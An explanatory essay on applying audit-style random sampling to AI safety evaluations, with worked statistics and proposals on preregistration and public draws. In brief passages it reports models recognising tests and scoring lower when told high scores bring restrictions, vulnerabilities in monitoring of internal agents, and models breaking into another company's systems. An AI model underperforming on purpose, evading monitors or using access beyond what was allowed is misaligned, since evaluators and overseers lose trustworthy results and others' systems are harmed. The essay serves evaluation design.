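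Suppose an auditor checks the 50 most suspicious-looking of a company's 1,000 invoices and finds $20,000 of overstatement. Multiplying that by 20 to estimate the total would give $400,000, which is probably too high because she chose invoices she expected to contain errors. If she also checks a random 50 of the other 950 and finds $500 of overstatement, she can multiply that by 19 to estimate $9,500 for those 950. Adding the $20,000 she already found gives an estimate of $29,500 for all 1,000 invoices.

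US auditors combine targeted and random checks in the same way. Under the PCAOB's *AS 2315*, an auditor individually examines any item whose possible error is too serious to leave to sampling. She then samples the others and adds the two results. She must compare the total with the largest tolerable error in the account, allowing for the chance that the sample understates the error.

The rule against projection also protects against false reassurance. If the 50 suspicious invoices had all been correct, the auditor couldn't have concluded that the ordinary ones were even more likely to be correct unless she knew that her suspicions were a reliable guide, which the standards don't let her assume.

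Neither set of standards requires random selection. IAASA's *ISA (Ireland) 530* (2022) calls a sample statistical only if the auditor selects items at random, so that each has a known chance of selection, and uses probability theory to evaluate the results. In a non-statistical sample, the auditor uses judgement to choose items that seem typical. Auditors may use either kind and must project the errors they find onto the whole population, but they can calculate the margin of error only for a statistical sample. Judging which items are typical is a form of prediction, and a wrong prediction can bias the result.

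The international standard is stricter about missing evidence and errors. If an auditor can't check a sampled item, perhaps because the company lost the paperwork, and has no suitable alternative check, the auditor must count it as an error. An auditor may treat an error as a fluke only in extremely rare circumstances, and only after gathering further evidence that it does not affect other items. A developer following these rules would count a safety test it could not complete as a failure, and would have to prove any claim that a faulty grading script caused a bad result.

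Auditors must also check that the list they sample from is complete. The PCAOB notes that sampling recorded items can't reveal items the company left out. To find unrecorded debts, an auditor can sample later payments and check whether the debts they paid off had been recorded. An AI evaluator could likewise start with user complaints or attacks published by outside researchers and check whether the developer's list contains a test for each.

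In August, the IAASB (2026), which writes international auditing standards, proposed revisions to its standard on audit evidence. The consultation is open until December 15.

### How many random checks are enough

If a share p of all items would fail, a single random check misses the problem with probability 1 − p. All of n checks miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so

chance of finding at least one failure = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

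If 1% of items would fail, 100 random checks have a 63% chance of finding a failure and 300 have a 95% chance.

The same formula gives an upper limit on the failure rate when n random checks find no failures. Setting the chance of missing every failure to 5% gives (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. For small p, the solution is close to p = 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The tester can then say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

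| Random checks | Chance of finding a failure if 10% fail | If 1% fail | If 0.1% fail | Upper limit after no failures (3/n) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 65% | 10% | 1% | 30% |
| 30 | 96% | 26% | 3% | 10% |
| 100 | Over 99.9% | 63% | 10% | 3% |
| 300 | Over 99.9% | 95% | 26% | 1% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | 63% | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | 95% | 0.1% |

The formula assumes the list is much longer than the sample. On a short list, a tester who never checks the same item twice has a higher chance of finding a failure than the formula gives. The landlord who drew five of her 20 smoke alarms had a 72% chance of finding at least one of the four dead ones, while the formula gives 67%.

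The rule of three also assumes that a check always detects a failure. If a grading program detects only half of them, the upper limit doubles to 6/n. The IRS adjustment for missed evasion suggests that a miss rate this high is realistic even when trained auditors examine returns almost line by line. The rule does not apply to hand-picked checks either.

### Election audits and when to stop

A risk-limiting audit compares a random sample of paper ballots with the machine count to check whether the announced winner of an election really won. If the announced winner is wrong, the chance that the audit fails to correct the result is no more than a fixed limit, such as 5%.

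Election officials publish the machine count and a list of where all the ballots are stored before they make the random draw, because someone who knew the draw in advance could make sure that only the selected ballots matched the count. In Colorado, which in 2017 became the first US state to run these audits statewide, officials roll ten-sided dice in public and feed the digits into a program that picks the ballots, and anyone can repeat the calculation.

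In the simplest version, officials keep a running score that starts at 1. Suppose the machine count shows 55% of votes for the winner and 45% for the loser. Officials multiply the score by 1.1 (0.55 divided by 0.5) for each sampled ballot that favours the winner, and by 0.9 for each that favours the loser. They stop and confirm the result if the score reaches 20. If it doesn't, they eventually count every ballot by hand, and the hand count replaces the machine count.

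The 5% limit holds because the score doesn't grow on average unless the announced winner really won. In a tie, half the ballots multiply the score by 1.1 and half by 0.9, so on average it stays at 1. If the announced winner lost, the score tends to shrink. A score that starts at 1 and doesn't grow on average has at most a one in 20 chance of ever reaching 20, so officials can check it after every ballot without weakening the guarantee. An ordinary 95% confidence interval doesn't allow this, because a tester who keeps checking and stops when the result looks good will be wrong more than 5% of the time.

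This audit examines many more ballots when an election is close. If the machine count is right, it examines about 600 ballots on average when the winner has 55% of the vote, and about 15,000 when the winner has 51%.

Officials can avoid most of this work if the machines keep a record of how they read each ballot. For a 55–45 result to be wrong, the machines must have misread at least 5% of ballots. By the rule of three, about 60 random ballots that all match their records would rule out that error rate with 95% confidence. A 51–49 result would take about 300. Practical versions also allow for a few mismatches. Officials can check fewer ballots because they are testing specific predictions recorded before the draw, so an AI developer with accurate forecasts for each test could reduce its checking in a similar way.

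### What AI evaluation has and lacks

Random checks work in these fields because someone has the power to carry them out. Election officials hold the paper ballots, and the IRS can demand a taxpayer's records, although it needs staff to read them. The Peterson Foundation's *IRS Staffing Cuts Will Reduce Revenues, Driving Deficits Higher* reports that the agency lost 28,312 employees between January 2025 and March 2026. An AI developer can run any test it can afford on its own model, but outside evaluators depend on the developer for access. METR had ten business days with Opus 5.5, enough for a few tasks but not for a large random sample of expensive ones.

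A check also needs a clear definition of an error. A ballot either matches the machine's record or it doesn't. Tax law is less clear-cut, but auditors can still put a dollar figure on an underpayment. AI evaluations meet this condition when a program can check the answer, as in software repair. The condition is much harder to meet when experts rate a biology project out of ten and nobody has said which score would be alarming, or when a model may be hiding what it can do.

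Independence from the audited party varies more. Taxpayers have no say in which returns the IRS draws, and dice rolled in public keep even election officials from choosing which ballots are checked. A company hires and pays its financial auditor, but the auditor decides which invoices to check. AI developers generally choose their own tests. Independent selection is the easiest condition to add, because a random draw takes almost no effort and needs no advance in testing methods.

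A complete list to sample from is harder to get. A benchmark is a complete list of its own tasks, so a developer can sample from it and project the result to the rest of that benchmark. No list comparable to an election's register of ballots exists for the wider range of dangers that a model might pose. Tax agencies face a milder form of this problem. The IRS can draw filed returns at random, but it needs other methods to estimate what people who don't file owe, and it has no estimate for companies that don't file or for tax on illegal income.

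## How random selection could be built into AI safety evaluation

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes a mix of targeted and random checks inside AI companies, though these would test people rather than models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes at least three quarters of their new code, and Bodkin and colleagues worry that staff will stop understanding it. Independent auditors would pick a piece of research, such as a change to how a model is trained, and question the people responsible for it, who would not be allowed to use AI to work out their answers. If nobody could explain the work, the company would have to pause any release that depends on it.

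The auditors would have a fixed number of audits and wide discretion over how to use them. They could use some to follow up on warning signs, such as people paying less attention to code. Bodkin and colleagues found that human reviewers in open-source AI projects now leave fewer than half as many comments per line as in early 2024. The auditors would choose other audits at random to track trends. The table gives the number of random audits needed to find at least one failure.

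| Share of work that would fail | Audits for a 50% chance | Audits for a 90% chance | Audits for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |

Random audits would quickly expose a widespread loss of understanding. For rarer failures, Bodkin and colleagues say that auditors need the warning signs.

Auditors may drop a planned audit if their preparation suggests little risk, but they must carry out any audit chosen by the random draw. Otherwise they could excuse projects after the draw, and nobody would know the real inclusion probabilities. Bodkin and colleagues also want separate reports on random and targeted audits, since only the random ones show how common failures are. No company has tried the scheme yet.

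### Adding a random check to existing proposals

When testing models, a developer could add random checks to the staged approach of Mougan and colleagues, which runs cheap tests first. In their cybersecurity example, a developer might never run CyberGym on a model that does badly on the screening test, HonestCyberEval. CyberGym is more realistic and appears to cost the most of the three benchmarks they compare. The developer could run it after a randomly chosen one in five reassuring results on the cheap test, to learn how often that test misses something. Mougan and colleagues want testing to continue until evaluators are confident enough in their estimate of the risk, and these checks would give evaluators a better reason for that confidence.

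Gooen (2018), in *Prediction-Augmented Evaluation Systems*, suggests forecasting everything and checking a random part. In his example, a trusted reviewer can't read every research paper, so other people predict the score she would give each of 100 papers. A month later she reviews ten of them, drawn at random. After several rounds, outsiders know how far to trust the predictions for papers she never reads. Because she reviews only ten, she can also spend longer on each, perhaps 40 hours instead of four. Gooen considers letting her choose the most doubtful predictions to check, which might be more efficient, but forecasters might then concentrate on the papers they expected her to choose. Similarly, *AutoEval Done Right* uses a small set of human labels to correct a larger set of AI labels.

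The other 90 papers have only predicted results. Ma and Zhao argue that predictions may guide what to test next, but that only real results should support a conclusion. They construct a case in which a program treats its own predictions as measurements and, without running any real tests, always certifies the worse of two candidates.

Preregistration, which means filing a plan before collecting any data, would let outsiders check that a developer had followed such a scheme. In *PREP-Eval*, Carro, Burnell and colleagues propose that evaluators file their goals, methods and planned analysis in a time-stamped repository, publicly or privately, and later explain every departure from the plan. *STREAM (ChemBio)* asks developers to state which results would have changed their conclusion. For full credit, they must also say whether they registered that interpretation in advance.

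Few evaluators seem to preregister. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) calls the practice "virtually non-existent" in AI safety evaluation, although Carro and colleagues note that the UK AI Security Institute uses it. In *Evaluation Cards* (2026), Reuel, Chim and colleagues built a public database of 635 benchmarks with a field for a preregistration link. The field was empty for all 635, though some may be empty only because the database's sources don't record such links. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) suggests that conferences, journals and funders could change their rules to encourage preregistration. However, these bodies have little influence over what a company puts in a system card.

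Preregistration alone also doesn't address how tests are chosen. A developer could file excellent plans for 24 evaluations that it expects its model to pass. To prevent this, the developer would also have to register the evaluations it might not run.

### A design with 60 evaluations

In a hypothetical example, a developer lists 60 evaluations it could run on a new model. For each one, it records what result would count as a failure and how likely it thinks a failure is. It can run only 24, so it runs the 15 with the most worrying forecasts and nine chosen from the other 45 using a public random number.

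| Group | Evaluations listed | Inclusion probability | Evaluations run | Weight of each result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most worrying forecasts | 15 | 100% | 15 | 1 |
| All others | 45 | 20% | 9 | 5 |

Suppose the model fails three of the 15 and passes all nine of the others. The raw failure rate is 3 in 24, or 12.5%, but the weighted estimate for the whole list is

(3 × 1 + 0 × 5) / 60 = 5%

If the model had also failed one of the nine, that failure would count as five, and the estimate would be 13%.

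Nine clean results are weaker evidence than they may seem. The next table shows how often they would occur if some of the 45 evaluations would end in failure.

| Evaluations out of 45 that the model would fail | Chance that all nine drawn are clean |
|---|---|
| 1 | 80% |
| 2 | 64% |
| 5 | 31% |
| 9 | 11% |
| 12 | 4% |

The developer could say with 95% confidence that the model would fail at most 11 of the 45. Adding the three known failures gives a failure rate of between 5% and 23% for the whole list. The developer could not conclude that the other 36 evaluations were safe to skip, because if just one of the 45 would reveal a dangerous flaw, the draw would have an 80% chance of missing it.

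These limits also assume that an evaluation detects a failure whenever there is one, which random selection can't ensure. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, models can sometimes tell that they are being tested, and in some experiments they scored lower after being told that high scores would lead to restrictions. If each evaluation detected a failure only half the time, nine clean results would be consistent with as many as 24 failures among the 45.

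The nine results also test the forecasts. Suppose the developer gave each of the 45 evaluations a 4% chance of failure. If those forecasts were right and the results were independent, the chance of two or more failures among the nine would be slightly less than 5%. A developer that saw two failures would have good reason to distrust its forecasts for the 36 skipped evaluations and to run more of them.

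A developer would learn more by repeating the draw for each new model. Over nine models, about as many as Anthropic released between April and November 2026, the draws would produce 81 random results, and any evaluation that stayed in the lower group throughout would have an 87% chance of running at least once. If none of the 81 results were failures, the developer could say with 95% confidence that no more than 13 of the 405 possible results in that group (3%) would have been failures. But the 3% limit is an average over the nine models, and the newest could have a much higher failure rate than the others.

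Averaging a biology trial with a test for phishing emails may not make sense. Mougan and colleagues say that even comparing how informative two evaluations are takes several measures and a value judgement. A developer should therefore report each failure and its severity separately, and use the weighted estimate only for how many evaluations on the list the model would fail. That estimate can be accurate even if some failures matter far more than others, but it doesn't measure total risk. The developer could also make a separate draw for each kind of risk, but with nine draws and five kinds of risk, it would have only one or two random results for each, too few to learn much about any of them.

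Cost is a more practical problem. Suppose five of the 45 evaluations are expensive human trials. A plain draw of nine would include one trial on average, but there is a 26% chance that it would include two or more. The developer could avoid this by drawing exactly one of the five human trials and eight of the 40 cheaper evaluations. Every evaluation would keep its one-in-five chance, and the developer would know in advance to pay for one trial. With only one trial result, it couldn't estimate how much the trials vary. If it couldn't afford one trial per model, it could pick two of the nine models at random and run one randomly drawn trial on each. Each trial would then have a 2 in 45 chance of running on a given model, so each result would get a weight of 22.5.

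### Why not spend everything on the worst risks?

Catastrophic risk depends on the worst thing a model might do, not on its average result. If the developer only wants to find the worst failure, it should spend the whole budget on targeted tests. In the design above, the nine random evaluations would find a fifth of the flaws that the top 15 missed. The next nine on the forecaster's list would find more than a fifth, if the ranking was still better than chance at that point.

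Suppose the model has one dangerous flaw, which only one evaluation would reveal. If the forecaster has a 70% chance of ranking that evaluation in the top 15 and a 12% chance of ranking it in the next nine, running the top 24 would find the flaw 82% of the time. The mixed design would find it 76% of the time.

The developer would give up those six percentage points to find out whether its ranking can be trusted. If it always ran the top 24, it could not check the 82% figure, because it would never see the flaws that lower-ranked evaluations would have found.

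A developer should test for a danger it already knows about, rather than leave the choice to a lottery. If outside researchers publish a new attack, the developer should put the matching evaluation in the group it always runs. It might also reasonably draw fewer random evaluations for a model it is worried about. But if it drew only three and the model passed them all, the model might still fail as many as 27 of the 45, compared with 11 if it had passed nine.

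Some harms are too rare for ordinary benchmarks, no matter who chooses the benchmarks. By Kaur's figures, if an unsafe model causes harm less than about 1.4 times in 100,000 prompts and an acceptable model does so half as often, even 100,000 prompts with no harm would not halve the odds that the tested model is unsafe. For such harms, the list should include strong red-team campaigns with measured success rates.

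### Who writes the list and makes the draw

A developer could still manipulate the result by adding trivial evaluations to the list. Suppose the model would fail five of the 60 evaluations, a rate of 8%. Adding 45 that it was sure to pass would bring the rate below 5%. The nine random draws would then come from 90 evaluations instead of 45, so each evaluation's chance of being run would also fall from 20% to 10%.

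Outsiders should therefore be able to add evaluations and challenge near-duplicates, and the developer should have to publish a reason for removing one. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) similarly recommends that audit reports list what the auditors left out and whether the reason was a lack of resources, irrelevance or a refusal of access. It also recommends that auditors define their own measures and widen an audit if they discover something unexpected. No list covers attacks that nobody has thought of, and the paper describes loosely structured red-teaming as still essential for finding new kinds of failure.

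The developer knows its model best but has the most to gain from a favourable list, so an outside evaluator with enough access would be a better choice to hold the final version. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes two early cases in which evaluators worked inside a company. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks testing some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. That summer, METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its models had broken into another company's systems, but they couldn't query the model involved. An evaluator with so little access could hold the list and watch the random draw, but it couldn't run the evaluations.

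The chief executives of both companies have since promised to give independent evaluators access similar to that of employees. Charnock and colleagues recommend that such evaluators work inside companies continuously and publish detailed reports at least every three months. Evaluators with that much access could check that the developer ran every evaluation in the draw.

An evaluator that depends on a developer for money or access may hesitate to report bad news. Bodkin and colleagues suggest that mandatory audits by someone the company doesn't choose would be strong protection. Outsiders often can't judge an evaluator's independence from what it publishes. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) scored 20 evaluation reports from developers and outside groups on a scale from 0 to 2. The average score was 0.15 for information about how the evaluators were chosen and paid.

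A regulator could require the draw and keep a copy of the list. Charnock and colleagues note that the European Union's code of practice already calls for independent evaluators, and that an Illinois law requires large developers to hire an outside auditor every year. Neither requirement, as they describe it, involves random selection. Regulators may lack the expertise to judge whether a list of 60 evaluations is any good, so the developer could draft the list, an outside evaluator could add to it and approve it, and the regulator could store the approved version.

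The draw doesn't require trusting anyone. The developer could announce that it will use the winning numbers from a particular public lottery, drawn after the evaluator approves the list. Anyone could repeat the calculation, as with the dice that Colorado election officials roll, so the developer couldn't redraw without people noticing.

The developer could still rerun an evaluation until the model passed. If a model that should fail passes by luck 30% of the time, five attempts give it an 83% chance of at least one pass. The plan should therefore fix the number of runs and how to combine their results, and an evaluator should have access to the full log. If the grading script turns out to be faulty, the developer can publish a corrected result beside the original one.

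The developer could also retrain the model to pass the nine evaluations in the draw. To prevent this, it should commit to one version of the model before the draw. Brundage and colleagues want companies to promise not to train on evaluation material without the auditors' consent. They also suggest planting distinctive data in the tests so that auditors can later detect whether a model was trained on them. A developer should repair any flaw it finds, but the repaired model is a new model, and the earlier results may not apply to it. A new draw would show whether the repair had caused problems elsewhere.

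### Publishing the skipped evaluations

*EvalSafetyGap* recommends that testers register their methods in advance, keep results that show no effect, and publish a dated list of evaluations for each version. In the design with 60 evaluations, that list would have 60 rows. Three of them might look like this:

| Evaluation | Forecast chance of failure | Inclusion probability | Status | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
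| Planning a virus experiment, with biologists | 30% | 100% | Run for certain | Pass |
| Obeying instructions hidden in an email | 6% | 20% | Drawn | Fail, counts as five |
| Writing phishing messages in Portuguese | 3% | 20% | Not drawn | None |

The last row shows that the developer considered the test, expected a pass and didn't run it. Someone could still run it later on a saved copy of the model. The database that Reuel and colleagues built could be an example of how to present such rows, since it shows which information is missing without grading developers.

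Some descriptions would be dangerous to publish, and a list of untested weaknesses could help attackers. The developer could instead publish a cryptographic hash of each sensitive row, a short code that would no longer match if anyone changed the row. An evaluator with the full list could confirm that the codes match. Charnock and colleagues would let developers remove sensitive details from public reports, but not findings that are merely unfavourable. Under their proposal, the evaluator would also say whether the missing details affect the conclusions.

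### Doing without a lottery

The simplest alternative is to run the same set of evaluations on every model. This prevents the developer's expectations for a particular model from influencing the choice, and lets readers compare models directly. But developers would know the tests in advance and could train for them, deliberately or not, which Brundage and colleagues call overfitting to known evaluation sets. The set would also become outdated as models changed. And if a developer ran the same 24 of the 60 evaluations every time, it would never get results from the other 36. A developer that uses random selection could still include a few fixed evaluations among the 15 that it runs for certain, to allow comparisons between models.

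Letting outsiders choose the tests removes the developer's influence over the selection but not the selection bias. Good outside testers look where they expect to find problems, as METR did at Anthropic, so their results can't show how common problems are elsewhere. The tests they choose are more likely to find serious flaws than tests chosen by lottery, so a developer could let them choose some of the 15 tests.

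A developer that rejects both random selection and assumptions about the missing results can publish the lowest and highest possible failure rates. Suppose it runs the 24 evaluations with the most worrying forecasts and the model fails three. If the model would pass all 36 others, the overall failure rate is 5%, and if it would fail them all, the rate is 65%. With the same number of runs and the same three failures, the mixed design gave a range of 5% to 23%, at 95% confidence. The wider range is certain to contain the true rate, and any developer that publishes its full list can calculate it without changing how it chooses tests.
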